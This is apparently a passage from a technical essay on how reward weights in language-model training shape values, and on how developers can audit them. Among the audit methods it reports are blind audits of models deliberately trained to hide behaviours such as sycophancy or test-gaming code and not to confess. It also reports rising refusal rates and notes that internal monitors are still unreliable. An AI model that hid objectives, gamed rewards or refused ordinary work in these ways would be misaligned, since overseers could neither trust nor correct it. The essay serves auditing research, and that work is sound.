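Liu and colleagues repeated their tool-use experiment five times per method. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and GRPO averaged 30.2%. The team also varied a reward weight in the mathematics experiment, but measured only outputs in both experiments.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

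Instead of mixing the rewards, developers can mix the trained models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained model and train a separate copy on each reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The developer still has to choose the shares $\lambda_i$, but can try many values after training and compare the results. This could save a lot of computing. With five rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, training a separate policy for every possible weighting would take 1,001 runs, while averaging takes only five.

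Interpolating between the parameters of trained models also makes the effect of a small change in $\lambda$ more predictable. With two models, moving $\lambda$ from 0.50 to 0.55 shifts every parameter by 5% of the distance between them. A network's internal activity on a fixed input is a continuous function of its parameters, so it can't jump, though it can still change steeply. Both settings use the same two training runs, so chance differences between runs don't obscure the comparison, but repeating those runs with new seeds could give a different pair of models.

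The method works if a model made by averaging two others scores at least their average on every reward. Rame and colleagues found that this held in tasks including summarising text, captioning images and simulated walking. On two summarisation datasets, they also compared averaged models with models trained on mixed rewards, which take more compute to train, by measuring how far each set fell short of an ideal point. The averaged models did slightly worse on one dataset (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on the other (1.176 against 1.186).

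Successful averaging suggests that the models organise their internals in similar ways. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units, the first measuring warmth and the second brevity, and its output is the first minus the second. A second copy swaps the units and their output signs, so it behaves identically. In the average of the two copies, both units measure the same blend of warmth and brevity, and the output coefficients cancel, so the output is always zero. If two large networks had arranged their features this differently, their average would probably fail as well. Averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch, but copies that start from the same pretrained model tend to stay close together.

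But smooth interpolation does not prove that two models rely on the same features. Suppose two inputs always have the same value during training, and one model outputs the first while the other outputs the second. Every average of these models is also correct on the training data, although each model depends on an input that the other ignores. The difference would appear only when the two inputs differed. Rame and colleagues compared the models' rewards along the path, not their internal features. Measuring feature reliance at several values of $\lambda$ would take little extra work, because the models already exist.

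Longer reinforcement learning may also make models trained from the same starting point harder to average, because of the different shortcuts that *Sparsity Curse* reports.

### Rewarding wanted traits directly

Developers can also change what they reward, in the hope that good behaviour will extend beyond the training situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. They used a language model to generate difficult conversations in 12 fields, each with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data only.

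The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. It gained 9.1 percentage points on average. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the researchers limited the new data to health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health tests.

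These two results are the best sign of stability in the study, because improvements were broad even after large changes in the mixture of subjects. But the researchers did not compare the policies' priorities in detail, so policies with similar gains could still make different trade-offs.

Another result shows how much the reward still matters. The researchers trained a further model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original trait reward improved seven. Changing the reward on a twentieth of the data therefore had a large effect on behaviour. (Anthropic's inoculation prompting, by contrast, changed what models learned by describing the same behaviour differently in the prompt.)

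This method mostly replaces the choice of weights with choices about traits, grading criteria and the 5% share. Some traits, such as truthfulness, are widely accepted, but others are more contestable, such as "anti-hierarchy governance", which means resisting decisions based on prestige or dominance. Traits can also conflict, in which case the criteria for each conversation implicitly determine which one counts more. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not definitive and that the choice of values needs wider public discussion.

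The weights among traits would matter less if good traits tended to occur together, because any mixture would then favour nearly the same answers. Tests of 13 OpenAI models give some evidence that they do. Scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is clearly above chance but far below what a single shared trait would produce. A more direct test would train models on different selections or weightings of the 15 traits and compare how they resolve conflicts.

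One drawback is that the trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%. Refusals do not explain all of the improvement, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs. The study also did not measure internal features, so the model may have acquired more general values or learned what graders of such conversations reward.

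### Stable but wrong

A policy that flattered its users under every defensible weighting would be stable, but it could be harder to correct, because adjusting the reward within that range would not stop the flattery. Sensitivity to weights can also be a useful warning. If a policy's honesty depends on whether a coefficient is 0.1 or 0.2, its designers learn that their reward leaves something important unsettled. A method that hides this dependence could make them too confident. Jagadeesh and colleagues raise a related concern about their own work, that training could lock in undesirable personas as well as good ones.

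The definition of stability covers only weightings that the designers consider equally defensible, so a stable policy can still respond when they deliberately change their aims. Stable faults are also easier to find because they should appear in every run, whereas an unstable fault may be absent from the run that the developer tests. If values vary with small changes in the weights, developers can learn little about a model's successor from a careful evaluation of that model.

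Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can resist harmful influence without resisting all influence. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice raised both scores by about 0.09. The trait-trained model also lost less of its good behaviour than a comparison model after further training on harmful medical advice. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so that result may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits.

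This only partly answers the objection. The prompts were harmful or helpful by the same standards the developers used in training, so a model trained on bad standards might resist good advice just as firmly. Value stability is therefore worth pursuing only alongside ways to discover and correct mistaken values. The model's score on openness to correction, one of the trained traits, rose from 0.264 to 0.468 but was still almost the lowest of the seven traits tested.

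## Auditing the choice of reward weights

Methods that reduce dependence on reward weights still leave developers with weights, thresholds or grading criteria to choose. An auditor wants to know which weights the developer used, which others would have been as easy to defend, and whether any of those would have changed what the model relies on in its reasoning. A log of the values the developer tried, with reasons for rejecting them, would cover the first two, but the third has to be measured.

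The weights alone can also mislead an auditor. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pacman with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. An agent trained on exactly these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains many of them. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the agent receives each reward as well as its weight.

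### Distances between rewards

The check that needs the least compute takes place before training. The auditor samples several answers to each prompt from the starting model, scores them under both sets of weights, and counts the prompts on which the best answer changes. For agents that take many steps, researchers have developed ways to measure the distance between whole reward functions.

Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing the optimal policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove both effects with a measure called EPIC. They first replace each reward $R$ with

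$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Shaping cancels out of this expression. For example, raising the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount. They then calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and convert it to a distance:

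$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, which is the reward lost by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward. They also tested the measure in a maze, training nine policies on each reward:

| Reward used in training | Distance from true reward, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True reward earned |
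|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance was small even though the resulting policies failed. An auditor of a language model faces the same problem when sampling answers only from the starting model, because training may lead the policy to answers that the starting model almost never writes. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards in situations outside their training data, where their values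 are inaccurate.

A more basic limit of EPIC for questions about weights is that a small distance cannot show that two policies will give the same answers, let alone rely on the same features. For a reward on whole answers, EPIC's adjustment subtracts the average reward for the prompt. Suppose warmth and brevity scores vary equally and independently across answers. Rewards with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 on warmth then correlate at 0.9992, a distance of only 0.02. Yet for the warm answer A and the brief answer B discussed earlier, the optimal policy switches completely between those two weights. The results are compatible because the switch changes the reward by only 0.002, and EPIC limits only lost reward.

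Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a family of distances with stronger guarantees:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\big(s(R_1),\,s(R_2)\big), \qquad s(R) = \frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

The function $c$ removes shaping and the redistribution of reward between outcomes, $n$ measures the size of what remains, and $m$ is an ordinary distance. One choice of $c$ replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage over what a fixed policy, such as acting at random, would achieve. The resulting distance is zero only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance gives both a lower and an upper limit on the worst-case regret, so a large distance is a reason for concern.

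Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and estimates from samples can be noisy. In a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, while the estimate for opposite rewards was 1.71. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order, but noise of that size would hide the difference between rewards with similar weights.

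### Looking inside a reward model

If part of the reward comes from a network, an auditor can examine which inputs that network uses. This can expose a wrong rule, but it may not predict what a policy will learn. The maze network studied by Michaud and colleagues gave reward when no goal was visible, instead of when the policy reached one. When they tested it in a new maze with two goals, its outputs changed considerably, to about 0 at a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. But reaching a goal still gave more reward than not reaching one, and policies trained on the network's reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on the network's reward would fail if the maze contained an object that made all the goals disappear.

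Another of their networks predicted the reward in the Atari game Seaquest by watching the displayed score. Removing the display made its predictions much noisier, as expected from the saliency map. A policy trained on the noisy predictions still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward without the display. Michaud and colleagues point out that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the outputs greatly but doesn't affect the best policy. Swapping the two highest rewards can change the best policy completely, even though the outputs change only slightly.

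Newer work builds an SAE into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, insert one halfway through a Llama 3 model and discard the later layers. The reward is then a weighted sum of feature activations:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

Training on ordinary comparisons sets the weights $w_i$, so an auditor can read weights that would otherwise be implicit in the mixture of preference data. One positively weighted feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. When the researchers edited the weights of safety-related features, scores changed substantially on the targeted data and very little on other data.

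An auditor could train this kind of reward model on a 50/50 mixture and a 60/40 mixture and compare the weights. Training also changes the layers below the autoencoder, so the same feature number could mean something slightly different in the two models, and the auditor would have to check what activates it in each. The comparison would describe only the reward models, not the policies trained on them.

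### Splitting values by reward component

During training, an auditor can track which reward components drive an agent's decisions. Many agents learn to estimate action values, $Q(s,a)$. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the agent learn a separate estimate $Q_i$ for each component, so that $Q = \sum_i w_i Q_i$. The influence of a component is how much the direction in which the agent would adjust its action changes when the component is left out:

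$$I_i = \big\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \big\rVert = |w_i|\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q_i \big\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$. A component that equals 50 whatever the agent does adds a lot to the total but has no influence, while a smaller component can have a large influence if it depends heavily on the action.

In a simulation of a two-legged walker on rough ground, the penalty for falling had more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and many agents stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues then raised the weight on falling gradually from 0.01 to 1 instead of keeping it at 1. Over ten runs, agents with the gradual schedule moved further forward early in training. The researchers measured the agents' value estimates but not the features that the policy used. A policy can act against an agent's value estimates, as when Langosco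 and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran past the spot where their value estimates were highest.

MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the estimates apply only to the current policy, so they do not predict what the agent will do after retraining with new weights. GRPO, the usual method for language models, does not learn such estimates, so this check would require a different algorithm or an additional network.

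Septon and colleagues showed participants driving and Pacman agents trained with different weights. Participants identified the agents' priorities better when they saw value estimates split by reward component. Examples of each agent's most important decisions helped further when the priorities were similar. But most of the weights differed by large factors, such as 8 versus 1 for speeding up, so the results don't show whether people could distinguish nearby weights.

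### Tracking traits the reward does not mention

Language-model auditors can measure traits directly from sampled answers. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking undesired traits throughout training, not just at the end. Auditors can use the same samples to estimate how each reward component covaries with a trait. This covariance roughly predicts how a higher weight on that component would change the trait, but only for the next training step. For example, if user approval has a covariance of 0.05 with agreeing and −0.001 with checking arithmetic, a higher weight on approval would be expected to increase agreeing much more than it reduces checking.

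Traits inside the network are harder to track. Soubki and colleagues froze the layers they measured, but they note that this may be impractical in real training. Without frozen layers, an auditor would have to confirm at each checkpoint that the measured direction still represents the same concept.

### A worked audit with three reward components

The most direct check is to train sibling models, which differ only in their reward weights and random seed. Suppose a chat model's reward has weights of 1.0 on correctness, 0.30 on user approval and 0.10 on brevity, and its designers say they would have defended values 20% higher (1.2, 0.36 and 0.12) just as readily. Combining the two values for each weight gives eight sets of weights, and training a model on each set with three seeds takes 24 runs.

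Testing all eight combinations of the weights takes 24 runs, and every run contributes to the test of every weight. For each weight, the runs form 12 pairs that share a seed and the other two weights. Changing one weight at a time would take only 12 runs, but each weight's test would compare just three runs with three others.

Before training, the auditor chooses two features to test: the user's stated opinion and the number of tokens written so far. An SAE trained on the pooled activity of all 24 models allows these features to be compared across models. The auditor deletes the opinion feature from each model and records how much the model's probability of agreeing with the user falls, using the same prompts for every model. Some of these prompts should contain a mistaken opinion, so that correctness and approval favour different answers. The auditor also deletes the length feature and records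 how much the probability of ending the answer changes.

If a weight has no effect, each pair is as likely to show a rise as a fall, and at least 11 of the 12 pairs would move in the same direction 0.6% of the time. That is below the 0.8% threshold for six tests, which is the usual 5% divided by six. The auditor can therefore decide in advance to conclude that reliance on a feature depends on a weight if at least 11 pairs move in the same direction and the average change exceeds the seed baseline.

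These invented results are for the opinion feature, with a seed baseline of 0.033:

| Weight raised by 20% | Average change in reliance | Pairs moving in that direction | Dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.05 | 11 of 12 | Yes |
| User approval | +0.07 | 12 of 12 | Yes |
| Brevity | −0.02 | 8 of 12 | Not shown |

A split at least as uneven as eight to four would happen 39% of the time by chance, so the brevity result is weak evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule one out. If the differences between seeds follow a normal distribution, this design detects a change of 0.06 about 80% of the time and misses many smaller changes.

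GRPO is unaffected by the overall scale of the reward, so raising all three weights by 20% should change nothing. The six runs with all weights low or all weights high should therefore differ only by chance, and the three average changes should add up to about zero, as they do here. A clear failure of either prediction would suggest an error in the experiment.

If policies trained with a higher approval weight have also moved further from the starting model, the auditor can repeat the measurements on checkpoints with equal KL divergence from that model. Any difference that remains cannot be due only to how far the policies moved.

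### Cheaper versions

At the scale of Ai2's extended Olmo 3 run, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, the audit's 24 runs would take about 2.7 million. A developer could instead train all 24 models at a small size and then repeat only the most worrying comparison with the large model. Four large runs at each of two values would be enough for a basic test. If the developer has already predicted the direction of the difference from the small models, the two groups would separate completely in that direction by chance only once in 70 times.

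A reassuring result from small models is weaker evidence than a worrying one, because a reward weight may do damage only in larger networks, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. The effects of training also vary between model families, so the small models should at least be from the same family as the large one. Preferably, they should also come in several sizes, so that the auditor can see whether the effect grows with size. There appears to be no published test of whether dependence on reward weights in small language models predicts dependence in large ones.

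An audit could also use short training runs. Most of the amplification that Du and colleagues measured came in the first twelfth of training, so a short run could reveal many of the features that shift. It could still miss the effect of a small change in a reward weight, because small differences in reward add up over many steps.

### Blind audits for hidden objectives

Sibling models help only if the auditor knows what to measure. Blind audits test whether investigators can find a problem without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward, and three of the teams found it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that solved the same task 13% of the time on its own. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools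 and a search through the training data were key to success. The researchers also used this task to develop the agent, so the figures may be too high.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such audits on a wider range of models. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue. These rates are generous because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

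The success rate depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit overall, although in one group they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Sometimes the investigator failed to use the right evidence when a tool produced it. For a model that wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the SAE highlighted features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions.

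Researchers implanted all these behaviours deliberately, and a 20% change in a weight would probably have subtler effects. But an auditor of weights can compare sibling models. A blind audit could give the auditor six unlabelled models, three trained at each of two values of one weight, and ask which three had the higher value. A random guess would be right one time in 20. If auditors could tell from the models' internal activity but not from their ordinary answers, that would be good evidence of an internal difference that standard tests miss.

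Internal methods are becoming more necessary but remain unreliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team judged in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An audit of reward weights should therefore confirm any internal difference by changing the model's inputs or internal activity and observing how its behaviour changes.

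### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely begin such an audit because they do not know the weights. Mistral is an exception because it published a complete list, but OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update gave no weights. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe which priorities should prevail when they conflict. They do not give the weights used in training, so a reader cannot tell how closely the reward matched those priorities.

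Risk reports assess each training process as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, argues that it is "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes behind the models it covers produced unknown pervasive misalignment. A sibling comparison would test one choice within a process, and a developer could publish the result without releasing the model. The developer would need to state the weights, the range it considered equally defensible, the average and spread of each component's score, and the differences between seeds.

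The European Union's AI Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that explains their key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must give it to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. The Act's list of required contents does not specifically mention rejected reward weights or tests of nearby values.
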